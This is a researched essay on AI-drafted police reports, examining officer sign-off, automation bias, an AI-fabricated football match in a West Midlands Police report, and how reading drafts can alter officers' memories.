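Some agencies have also turned off the AI label, according to Tekendra Parmar's reporting for Mother Jones, summarized in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025). FlaglerLive reports that police departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, switched off transparency defaults. Frederick's department plants errors for its officers to find, but it too dropped its automatic label, so readers may not know that software wrote the draft.

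### The acknowledgement

Before submitting the report, the officer types their name below a statement. In Axon's default wording, the officer acknowledges that Draft One generated the report and says they have "reviewed the report in detail" and made any necessary edits. The officer also says they believe the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and are willing to testify to its accuracy if needed.

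The statement's central claim is that the text matches the officer's memory, so an officer who misremembers two minutes as twenty can honestly sign it. The wording doesn't mention the footage, and "in detail" could describe a slow read of the draft alone.

It is less clear what the officer is claiming about things they never perceived. The car color in Sergeant Gilmore's report could hardly be his recollection, even if it was accurate. According to Axon's *Draft One* product card, an officer can combine transcripts from colleagues' footage into a single narrative. This makes the problem worse, because the signer may then be claiming to remember a conversation that took place in another room. In the final clause, the officer offers to testify to "the accuracy of this report" rather than to a recollection, which is a broader promise than the one before it.

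Agencies can rewrite the statement that officers sign. Palm Beach County's version, which EFF published, omits "in detail". An agency could also add a declaration that the officer has compared the report with the recording, but the software would accept a typed name even if the officer had not done so. If an agency writes its own acknowledgement but selects Axon's default footer, the report will end with Axon's wording instead of the words its officers signed.

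Some officers may not be able to compare the draft with the recording. Draft One can show the transcript and recording next to the draft, but playing the recording requires a separate permission, which is off by default for new user roles in Axon Evidence. Until an administrator grants it, people in those roles can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't see or hear the footage.

Officers may also have to sign the acknowledgement before they revise the draft. Agencies that use another company's records system have to copy the narrative out of Axon's editor. Officers can copy 250 characters at a time, up to half the draft, before the acknowledgement appears, so they could copy five passages of that length from a 2,500-character draft without signing. A spokesperson for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers there typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise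 it and then transfer it to the records system. Under Axon's procedure, an officer copying the whole draft into Word would first have to sign that any necessary edits were done.

### Links from a sentence to the recording

Code Four, the start-up whose software also analyses video, tries to make checking easier. The reseller Carahsoft's page, *Law Enforcement AI Platform for Police Reports & Digital Evidence*, says every output links to the original evidence. An officer who doubts a sentence in Axon's side-by-side view has to find the right moment in the recording, whereas a link can take the officer straight there. This matters at the end of a shift when the footage runs for an hour.

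How much time this saves depends on how precise the link is. A sample on Code Four's home page shows a sentence about a suspect who fled on foot, with a time range of 39 and a half minutes and a button to show the transcript. This may only be a careless marketing example, but an officer who had to search that much footage to check one sentence would probably not bother.

Where a link leads also matters. If it leads only to the transcript, an officer who checks "twenty minutes" will find the same words there and may take the transcription error as confirmation. To catch the error, the officer has to hear the man say "two" on the recording. No link can lead to something the draft omits, such as the scratch on the brother's neck. Links make it easier to check what the software wrote, but the officer still has to decide to use them.

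Motorola Solutions sells tools with different review steps. Its *AI-Assisted Evidence Management* (2026) describes Narrative Assist, which builds a narrative from up to ten recordings and requires the owner of the evidence to verify it. That step resembles Axon's sign-off. With the company's Assisted Narrative, by contrast, the officer writes or dictates an account first and can then ask the software to compare it with up to ten sources, such as radio transcripts, emergency calls and camera footage. Motorola Solutions says the software points out discrepancies for the officer to review.

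If an officer writes "twenty minutes" and the recording contains "two", this arrangement could catch the mistake even if the officer doesn't suspect one. It could also miss the mistake if the software also transcribes the number as "twenty". An officer who sees no flagged discrepancies has a new reason not to play the recording.

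## Why reviewers miss errors in a fluent draft

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines, mostly in cockpits and hospitals, decades before language models could draft a police report. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks something because the output did not include it. In the invented apartment case, an officer makes an error of commission by leaving "twenty minutes" in the report, and an error of omission if the scratch on the brother's neck is left out because nothing in the draft brought it to mind.

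### Students, pilots and a computer that was usually right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that 80 volunteers took part and half flew with an automated aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students could always check it against instruments that were never wrong.

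When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

*Automation* also compared people with and without an aid on identical events, and found that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly. People did worse with the aid only when it failed, so whether it helped overall depended on how often it failed.

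*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that professional pilots also made both kinds of error in a simulator. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such research in the journal *Human Factors* in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

In a study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission, but not their errors of omission. The crews did no better than people working alone. A police supervisor who approves a report hours later is in a different position from a crew member, but the result is a reason not to assume a second reader will find what the first one missed.

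### How a careful officer comes to skim

Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias mainly in terms of attention. People have limited attention and tend to withdraw it from whatever a machine seems to be handling, especially when other tasks compete for it. They can also look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. An officer thinking about the next call could likewise read every word of "The male then threatened to kill the female" without absorbing it.

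Officers come to trust a drafting tool more with each good draft. An officer who has checked thirty drafts against the footage and found nothing important wrong has some reason to check the thirty-first less closely, which makes the habit hard to argue against. Research summarized in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people detect more of a system's failures when it fails more often, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, people who had come to rely on an AI system's direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors. Christian Quinn, the former deputy police chief, expects the same of officers, and told RTI International that people watch a new tool closely and then get comfortable with it. Officers may therefore be at their most careful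 during a trial that lasts only a few weeks.

When errors are rare, reviewers also get little practice at finding them. Suppose that 2% of drafts contain a consequential error and an officer catches 60% of those. An officer who reviews five reports a week will find an error in about one of every 83 drafts, or about one every four months. The airport research showed that laboratory searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how people watching for infrequent, unpredictable signals get worse at it over time.

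*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) lists fluent explanations among the reasons people find language models credible. Fluency is a fairly good guide to a human writer's knowledge. An officer who isn't sure who threw the first punch may well write a vague or clumsy sentence about it, and a sergeant can notice. A language model's sentence will be equally smooth whether the transcript was right or wrong. Fluency can also mislead people about their own understanding. In research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people who had fluent help from a language model felt that they understood the material well when they had learned the least.

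Officers often review drafts when they have little time. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, told RTI International about an agency where calls came in so fast that officers held their reports until the end of the shift and then ran into overtime. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* reports that heavy workloads tend to increase automation bias, which it attributes partly to a preference for the least mental effort. Careful checking also uses up the time that the software is supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes this problem with AI-drafted replies to patients, where errors and irrelevant details can add to doctors' editing. Buying the software to get officers back on patrol can therefore encourage them to skim drafts, even if the department never tells them to.

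### Doctors who sent the errors on

The closest published parallel to an officer reviewing a draft is a 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four replies contained false statements or harmful omissions.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each faulty draft got past 13 to 15 doctors, according to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent a given faulty draft unedited, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text without adequately fixing the error. This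 is direct evidence against treating a minimum number of changes as a sign of checking. In a survey, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

The study was small and the messages were simulated. Doctors may take more care with real patients, whom they may know and who can come to harm. But four of the 18 drafts were faulty, a high rate that should have made the doctors more alert than a long run of good drafts would.

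Clinicians in ordinary practice often reject or edit AI-drafted messages to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. In pilots reviewed in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but ignoring an unhelpful draft takes much less attention than finding one wrong fact in a good one. The findings also don't show how many errors remained in the replies clinicians sent.

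Expertise reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, viewing each image alongside a suggestion from what they took to be an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

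Some products link a draft to its evidence, and these links may make an officer more likely to accept the draft's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an experiment with 46 physicians, help from a language model raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right and a physician had first answered wrongly, a citation that seemed to support the model's answer raised the chance that the physician would adopt it from 34% to 77%. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, such a citation lowered the chance that the physician would keep the right answer from 92% to 35%. The physicians judged which citations were supportive, so the answers with those citations may also have been more persuasive for other reasons. Still, an officer whose link leads to a mistaken transcript is in much the same position as a physician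 with a supportive citation for a wrong answer.

### What a catch rate means for a thousand reports

Nobody has published the share of consequential errors that officers catch in real drafts, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a department generates 1,000 drafts and 200 of them contain one consequential error each. Officers sign all 1,000, correct every error they notice and add none of their own. If $N$ is the number of drafts, $e$ the share with an error and $c$ the share of errors caught, the number of signed reports with an error is

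$$N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

| Errors caught | Errors corrected | Signed reports with an error | Share of signed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 14% |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 8% |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 2% |

If officers caught errors at the same rate as the doctors in Biro's study, about a third, some 133 of the 200 faulty reports would go through. Review is worth having at every rate in the table, since all 200 would go through without it. But all 1,000 reports are signed whatever the catch rate, so a prosecutor can't tell from the signatures how well a department's officers catch errors.

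A better model can leave errors that are harder to catch. Suppose 100 of the 200 errors are obvious, like the frog, and officers catch 95 of them. The other 100 are plausible, like "twenty minutes", and officers catch 25. The overall catch rate is 60%, and 80 errors get through. The vendor then releases a model that makes no obvious errors but just as many plausible ones. The number of faulty drafts halves, but officers still catch only 25 of the remaining 100 errors, so 75 get through instead of 80. The catch rate falls from 60% to 25% even though officers are as careful as before.

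Officers might well become less careful, too, without obvious errors to remind them that the software makes mistakes. If they now catch only 15 of the 100 plausible errors, 85 get through, which is more than before the upgrade. A model that also made far fewer plausible errors would avoid this result. To show an improvement, a vendor therefore has to count the errors left in signed reports rather than rely on drafts looking better.

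### Whether signing makes people check

People may check a text more closely if they will have to answer for it, and some experiments support this. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students in the flight simulator who were made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, but not among accountable students. Wilkins, whose thesis covers this research, notes that little of the work on accountability involves automation.

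Other results are less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on the pilots in their study, it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that the final decision was their responsibility didn't help, but replacing each candidate's overall score with separate ratings on several factors did.

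Accountability may work when people expect someone to check their accuracy, which would reconcile these findings. An officer who signs a report could in principle face such a check, but may sign hundreds of reports before anyone compares one with the recording. The on-screen acknowledgement therefore probably works more like the reminder in the hiring experiment. Signing would come closer to the accountability that helped the students if officers knew that their department regularly checked a random sample of signed reports against the footage.

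No good evidence supports the easier method of moving the acknowledgement to the start of the review. A 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* seemed to support it, reporting that people lied less on a form when they signed an honesty statement at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others published six new experiments, including a direct replication with 1,235 people, and found no such effect. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in the original paper's field experiment on car insurance customers, and the journal retracted the paper.

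The finding would have been of limited use here even if it had held up, because it concerned people who knew the truth and were deciding whether to report it. An officer who signs a report containing "twenty minutes" usually believes that figure is correct.

### What the requirement does for the vendor and the department

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and compared what they expect of people with evidence of what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the required oversight. He argues that such policies can do harm because they make flawed tools seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the human overseers. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed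 form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

His argument is consistent with having officers review drafts. In the example above, a review that catches 60% of errors removes 120 of them. The harm comes when a department treats the review as a reason not to measure the catch rate.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes and gave less weight to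 the design of the systems they were using.

An officer who signs an AI-drafted report fits this description in some ways. The vendor chose the transcription service and wrote the model's hidden instructions, and the department decided which safeguards to turn on and whether officers could play the footage. If "two" becomes "twenty" in the draft, the officer's name is still on the report. But the officer has far more control than a pilot in a stalling aircraft, because the officer can take longer, leave a sentence out, or discard the draft and write the report unaided. It would also be bad for the accused if no one had to answer for the text. Quinn's worst case is an officer who testifies, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." Elish's argument is better read as a case for holding vendors and chiefs responsible as well as the officer.

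### The football match that never took place

In 2025, an error from a chatbot got through several layers of police review in England. West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, recommended that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv not attend a match at Aston Villa. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises on safety at large events, decided to give the visiting fans no tickets. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to provide a written report for another meeting on 24 October.

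The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there had been no such match. According to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, an interviewee told the chief inspector of constabulary that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The error was plausible because West Ham did play at home that evening, but against the Greek club Olympiacos. Anyone who looked up the fixture would have found the mistake within a minute, but evidently neither the commander who prepared the report nor the senior officers who approved it checked. Some of the report's contents had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, which should have validated them.

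The force was also slow to find out where the match had come from. Craig Guildford, then its chief constable, told a parliamentary committee in December that the source was "social media scraping". In January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepted that he had not meant to mislead the committee, since nobody had told him about the unauthorised use of Copilot. But it found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on its information.

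The original decision to exclude the fans came eight days before the report, so the invented match did not cause it. Other AI output may have contributed. The committee found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, and that some of these claims came from an AI search.

Besides automation bias, reviewers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Cooke concluded that it had shaped the force's assessment. People also exaggerated without AI's help. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later described as a "professional assumption". Officers who already saw the fans as a threat had little reason to question a detail that seemed to fit. Similarly, an officer who has decided that the brother in the apartment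 is the aggressor could miss mistakes in a draft if they all make the brother look worse.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford and three officers, as well as a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

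### The officer was there

A patrol officer can usually check a draft against memory, because the officer was at the scene. An officer who only patted a man down is likely to notice if the draft says he was handcuffed. Nobody in the West Midlands force could have checked the West Ham match this way. Biro's doctors were answering invented patients, and the officers in the Carnegie Mellon exercise were correcting reports of incidents they had not attended, so their miss rates may overstate how often patrol officers would miss errors.

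Reviews of medical notes give this reply some support. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it matters who reviews the notes and what they check them against. In a 2018 study of 217 dictated notes, Li Zhou and colleagues found 7.4 errors per 100 words in the software's text, 0.4 after professional transcriptionists corrected it, and 0.3 after the doctors who had dictated the notes reviewed and signed them. The doctors had few errors left to find, so these figures don't fairly compare the two groups. Still, most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose job was to compare the text with the recording and who had not met the patients.

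People don't always use accurate information that is available to them. The students in the flight simulator could see accurate instruments, and the radiologists could see the mammogram. An officer's memory is harder to consult than either, because the officer has to recall the event while reading a finished account of it, and that account may alter the memory. Officers also can't use memory to check details they never noticed.

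Having officers give their own account before they see the draft may matter more than having them sign it afterward. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that people over-rely on an AI system less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. Adams recommends a similar approach for police reports, in which officers supply an outline, rough notes or a spoken account before the model writes anything, and then edit every sentence. An officer who had noted "two minutes" and "scratch on his neck" before opening the draft would have notes to check it against, including for the detail the draft left out.

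## Checking the draft against a memory that the draft can change

An officer who was at the scene can use memory to correct a draft, but reading the draft may change that memory. People who witness an event and later read or hear a false account of it often report the false details as their own memories. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. In the apartment case, an officer who heard the brother say "two minutes" could read "twenty minutes" in the draft and come to remember hearing him say twenty.

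### The stop sign and the yield sign

The classic demonstration is *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978), in which 195 students saw slides of a red Datsun turning a corner and knocking down a pedestrian. About half saw the car at a stop sign and the rest saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned either the right sign or the wrong one in passing. After a 20-minute break, they picked the slides they had seen before from pairs of slides. When the question had mentioned the right sign, 75% picked correctly, compared with 41% when it had mentioned the wrong one, which is worse than guessing.

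The students might have remembered the right sign but gone along with the questionnaire. To test this, the researchers told another group that the question might have misled them, and asked which sign they had seen and which one the question had mentioned. Only two of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong sign said that the two signs were different.

Another of the 1978 experiments is closer to reading a draft report. Eighty students saw slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description, supposedly written by someone who had viewed the slides for much longer. They picked the right slide 70.8% of the time when the description left out the object being tested, and 55.3% of the time when it mentioned a wrong one. An officer may similarly trust an AI draft because it comes from a recording.

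Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from other supposed witnesses, and found the effect again. It shrank but did not disappear when participants had to bet points on their answers, so some of them had probably been deferring to the statements without having lost the original memory. An officer who defers to the draft will leave "twenty minutes" in the signed report, as will one whose memory has changed. The difference may matter later, because a lawyer who asks the officer "do you remember that yourself?" has some chance of undoing deference but much less chance of undoing a changed memory.

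*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, found that misleading information reduced memory accuracy by an average of 0.735 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average misled person remembers less accurately than about 77% of people who weren't misled. The effect varied widely between studies, so the average is not a reliable estimate of how much a particular draft would affect a particular officer's memory.

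Accurate information, by contrast, improves memory. In the 1978 experiments, students remembered the sign better after a question that mentioned the correct sign. A correct draft could therefore strengthen an officer's memory, so whether AI drafts help or harm memory overall depends partly on how often they are wrong.

### Delay, repetition and stress

People are more likely to adopt a false detail when they don't notice that it conflicts with what they remember, and a weaker memory makes the conflict harder to notice. In a 1978 experiment with 648 students, some were asked a misleading question about a sign they had seen in a series of slides. When the question came straight after the slides, 46% later picked the right sign. When it came just before the test, up to a week after the slides, only 31.5% did. The students misled just before the test were also more confident in their wrong answers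 than in their right ones, so an officer's certainty about a detail is weak evidence that it came from memory rather than from the draft.

One advantage of fast software is that an officer can check a draft five minutes after a call, when their memory is fresher than it would be if they saved up reports until the end of the shift.

Repetition also strengthens the effect. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people watched a film of a burglary and then answered questions that contained false details. People who encountered a false detail three times were more likely to adopt it than people who encountered it once. An officer who misses an error at sign-off may read it again before a hearing and once more before the trial.

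The evidence on stress is mixed, and timing seems to explain much of the difference. Very high stress during an event tends to make memory of it less accurate. But in *Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory*, people put under stress just before receiving false information accepted less of it. Officers may therefore be most likely to accept errors in the draft when they review it calmly after a frightening call. In another experiment covered by the 2025 review, people who had gone without sleep before seeing a crime formed more false memories of it, which is a concern for officers on night shifts.

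### An experiment with an AI-generated police report

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with a police report. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

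The misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with police. This raises a concern about a safeguard that relies on police officers, although a civilian who identifies with police may read a report quite differently from an officer who has written hundreds.

The researchers also tested two safeguards. One was active error monitoring, in which participants reviewed the report to find mistakes. The other was watching body camera footage of the incident. The journal article calls both "largely effective" at reducing the harm, while the same researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection "partial". The two descriptions are consistent if the safeguards removed much of the harm but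 not all of it.

The result for error monitoring supports sign-off as a safeguard, because reviewing officers are meant to look for mistakes. But the participants were told to look for errors in one report. An officer may have been reading accurate drafts for months, and Draft One's acknowledgement appears only after the officer has read the draft. To get the benefit found in the experiment, a department would have to give officers that instruction before the draft appears. It would also have to let them play the footage, which Draft One's default permissions do not allow.

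The experiment's main limitation is that participants only read about the incident, rather than responding to it as officers. An officer's memory of a call includes faces, sounds and the officer's own actions, which a sentence in a draft should be less likely to displace. Few officers would probably come to believe that they had handcuffed someone they only patted down, but a draft could more easily change their memory of a number that someone mentioned once.

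### People who were there

Better evidence on events people have lived through comes from a military study. In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) studied 861 members of the US Navy and Marines on a survival course with a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Each faced an interrogator alone for about half an hour and had to keep eye contact throughout. Interrogators slapped, punched or shoved those who did not comply.

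Some participants later filled in a questionnaire with misleading questions, such as one that asked them to describe the weapon their interrogator wore. Of these participants, 27% reported a weapon, compared with 3% of those who got neutral questions, and 98% reported a telephone in the room, compared with 10% of the neutral group. Some may have gone along with the questions without believing their answers, and the researchers had no time to find out which ones.

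Another part of the study avoids most of that problem. Participants had all sat through a propaganda speech, and some then watched a video of it that the researchers had altered to show the camp's staff carrying weapons. Participants then answered a neutral question about whether the instructors had been armed. Of those whose video showed armed staff they knew, 51% reported weapons, compared with 11% when the armed staff were strangers and 5% of those who saw an unaltered video. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people accept false information more readily from sources they know or regard as authorities. An AI draft appears in the department's own system and in the first person, as if the officer had already written it.

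The military participants were short of food and sleep, and few patrol calls resemble a mock interrogation. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that presence or training protects a person's memory. False memories of lived events can also last until a trial. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013) interviewed soldiers back from Afghanistan and mentioned an event that had never happened. Seven months later, 26% said they had experienced it, although they had denied it in the interview.

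Placeholders may have the same problem as the misleading questions. "Describe the weapon worn by your interrogator" implies that there was a weapon, and "[INSERT: describe injuries]" implies that there were injuries. A neutral placeholder would prompt the officer to say whether they saw any. The same caution applies to products that interview the officer aloud. In an experiment described in the 2025 review, witnesses questioned by an AI chatbot formed more false memories than those questioned conventionally.

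### Warnings

Warning people after they have read a false account can still reduce the misinformation effect. According to Loftus and colleagues' 2025 review, one meta-analysis found that such warnings cut the effect by nearly half on average, though in some studies they did nothing and in others they eliminated it. Warnings about a specific detail worked much better than general ones.

General warnings about AI look especially weak. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading AI-generated article. Teaching people in advance to distrust AI-generated information lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. The experiments tested reasoning about an article,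 not memory of an event, but they give little reason to expect much from a banner warning officers that AI can make mistakes. A specific warning, such as a mark on the word "twenty" showing that the transcription was uncertain, might do more.

Planted errors could in theory work as warnings too, but the evidence is mixed. In a 1979 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus found that people resisted a false detail that blatantly contradicted what they had seen, and that encountering one made them more resistant to subtler false details. If the second effect were reliable, an absurd error in a draft's first paragraph, such as a squirrel, might protect an officer's memory against a subtler one in the third, such as "twenty minutes". But O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* and found neither result, as Loftus (2025)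 discusses in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*. Nobody seems to have tested errors as absurd as Axon's squirrels.

### What an officer remembers after writing, and after reading

Even a perfect draft may leave the officer with a weaker memory than writing the report would have. People remember material better when they produce it than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, some people complete a word pair such as "open–cl____" while others read the finished pair. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, found that producing the material improved memory by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who produced the material would outscore about 66% of those who only read it.

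In a meta-analysis of studies comparing recalling material with studying it again, Rowland (2014) found that practice helped later memory more when people had to recall the material from scratch than when they only had to recognize it. An officer starting from a blank page has to recall what happened first, what people said and where everyone stood, while an officer reviewing a draft only has to recognize whether each sentence is right. A hurried officer may not check each sentence.

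Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, expects officers to remember incidents less well as departments have them review reports instead of writing them. He told RTI International that friends still call to ask whether he remembers incidents from his time on patrol, and that he doesn't remember them because he never wrote about them. He also asked listeners to imagine being a sergeant who has to recall, a year later, either a report they wrote or another officer's report they read. Most people would expect to remember the one they wrote better.

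It is reasonable to expect officers to remember less of an incident when they review an AI draft than when they write the report themselves, but nobody appears to have tested this on officers. Remembering word pairs in an experiment is very different from remembering a fight in an apartment, and an officer who edits a draft heavily does some of the writing. An officer can also reread the report before testifying, which would make up for some of the loss, but not for details the report leaves out. If a defence lawyer asks eight months later whether a man in that fight had any marks on him, and the report doesn't mention his scratch, the officer has only memory to rely on. A department could test this by randomly assigning routine incidents to officer-written or AI-drafted reports and questioning the officers six months later about details missing from the reports.

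### The ACLU's case for recording memory first

The ACLU makes the fullest argument for protecting the officer's memory. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) starts from the idea that a case should have as many independent sources of evidence as possible. Footage and an officer's memory are two such sources, and each includes things the other misses. A camera can't record, for instance, whether a man seemed frightened or hostile. If the report is only an AI summary of the footage, Stanley writes, "you have one, plus a derivative summary of it", and the summary can also contaminate the officer's memory. He therefore wants officers to give their account before they see any video or AI text.

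Stanley's second concern is dishonesty. An officer who sees what the camera missed knows which lies the recording can't disprove. The software could also supply a justification after the fact. Suppose an officer searches a man without good grounds, and the microphone picks up a bystander's remark that the officer never heard, "he's got a gun". The remark appears in the draft, and the signed report then reads as if the remark had prompted the search. Courts judge a search by what the officer knew at the time, and an account written before the draft would show that.

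This complicates one of the best arguments for the software. Sergeant Gilmore's draft preserved the car's color, which is useful for establishing that fact. But if the question is why he stopped a particular car, the draft makes the answer less clear, because readers can't distinguish what he knew from what his microphone recorded.

Stanley also takes up Ferguson's point that having to write down the reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the limits on their power. This is plausible, though an officer can learn to write the expected reasons without thinking about them, and Stanley offers no measurement of the effect.

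He concludes that departments should not let officers use AI to draft reports from body camera audio. He suggests instead that officers dictate their account, software transcribe and lightly tidy it, and the department keep the audio. The software could still turn "two" into "twenty", but anyone could check the transcript against a recording of the officer's own words.

### Whether to watch the footage before writing

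Police departments were arguing about memory and video long before they had AI drafts. Those who want officers to watch the footage before writing point out that people under stress miss and forget things, and that an honest mistake in a report can wreck a case or a career. Those who want officers to write first answer that an officer who has watched the video may describe the video instead of what they remember. According to data cited in *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020), most of the 50 largest American departments gave officers unrestricted access to footage. A minority made them write a report or answer questions first, especially after a shooting or an allegation of misconduct.

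The same three researchers tested both orders. They fitted 97 students with chest cameras in virtual reality and had them watch a two-minute theft in a bar. A week later, half the students wrote a statement. Next, half of each group watched their own footage while the rest watched a nature documentary. Everyone then wrote a final statement or amended the first one.

| Group | Correct details in final statement | Incorrect details | Accuracy |
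|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote, watched footage, amended | 42.3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| Watched footage, then wrote | 47.1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| Wrote, no footage, amended | 29.0 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Wrote once, no footage | 29.1 | 2.9 | 91% |

Watching the footage helped, but it also led students to drop true details that their cameras had missed. Their heads pointed an average of 38 degrees away from their chest-mounted cameras, so they had seen much that the cameras did not record. Such details made up 4% of the correct details in the final statements of students who had watched the footage, compared with 8% for those who had not.

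The researchers had expected writing first to preserve these off-camera details, but they survived only in the statements students wrote before watching the footage. After watching it, these students deleted an average of 2.3 correct details and only 0.7 incorrect ones. The number of deletions varied widely, so a few students probably account for much of this average. The students also added more than ten correct details each, so their final statements were still much better overall.

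Writing an account before reading the AI draft may not protect an officer's memory from the draft's errors either. The meta-analysis of 480 studies found that testing people's memory of an event before exposing them to misinformation did not significantly change how much the misinformation affected them, contrary to earlier findings. The stronger reason to write first is that it creates a record from before the officer saw the draft, which is useful only if the department keeps it.

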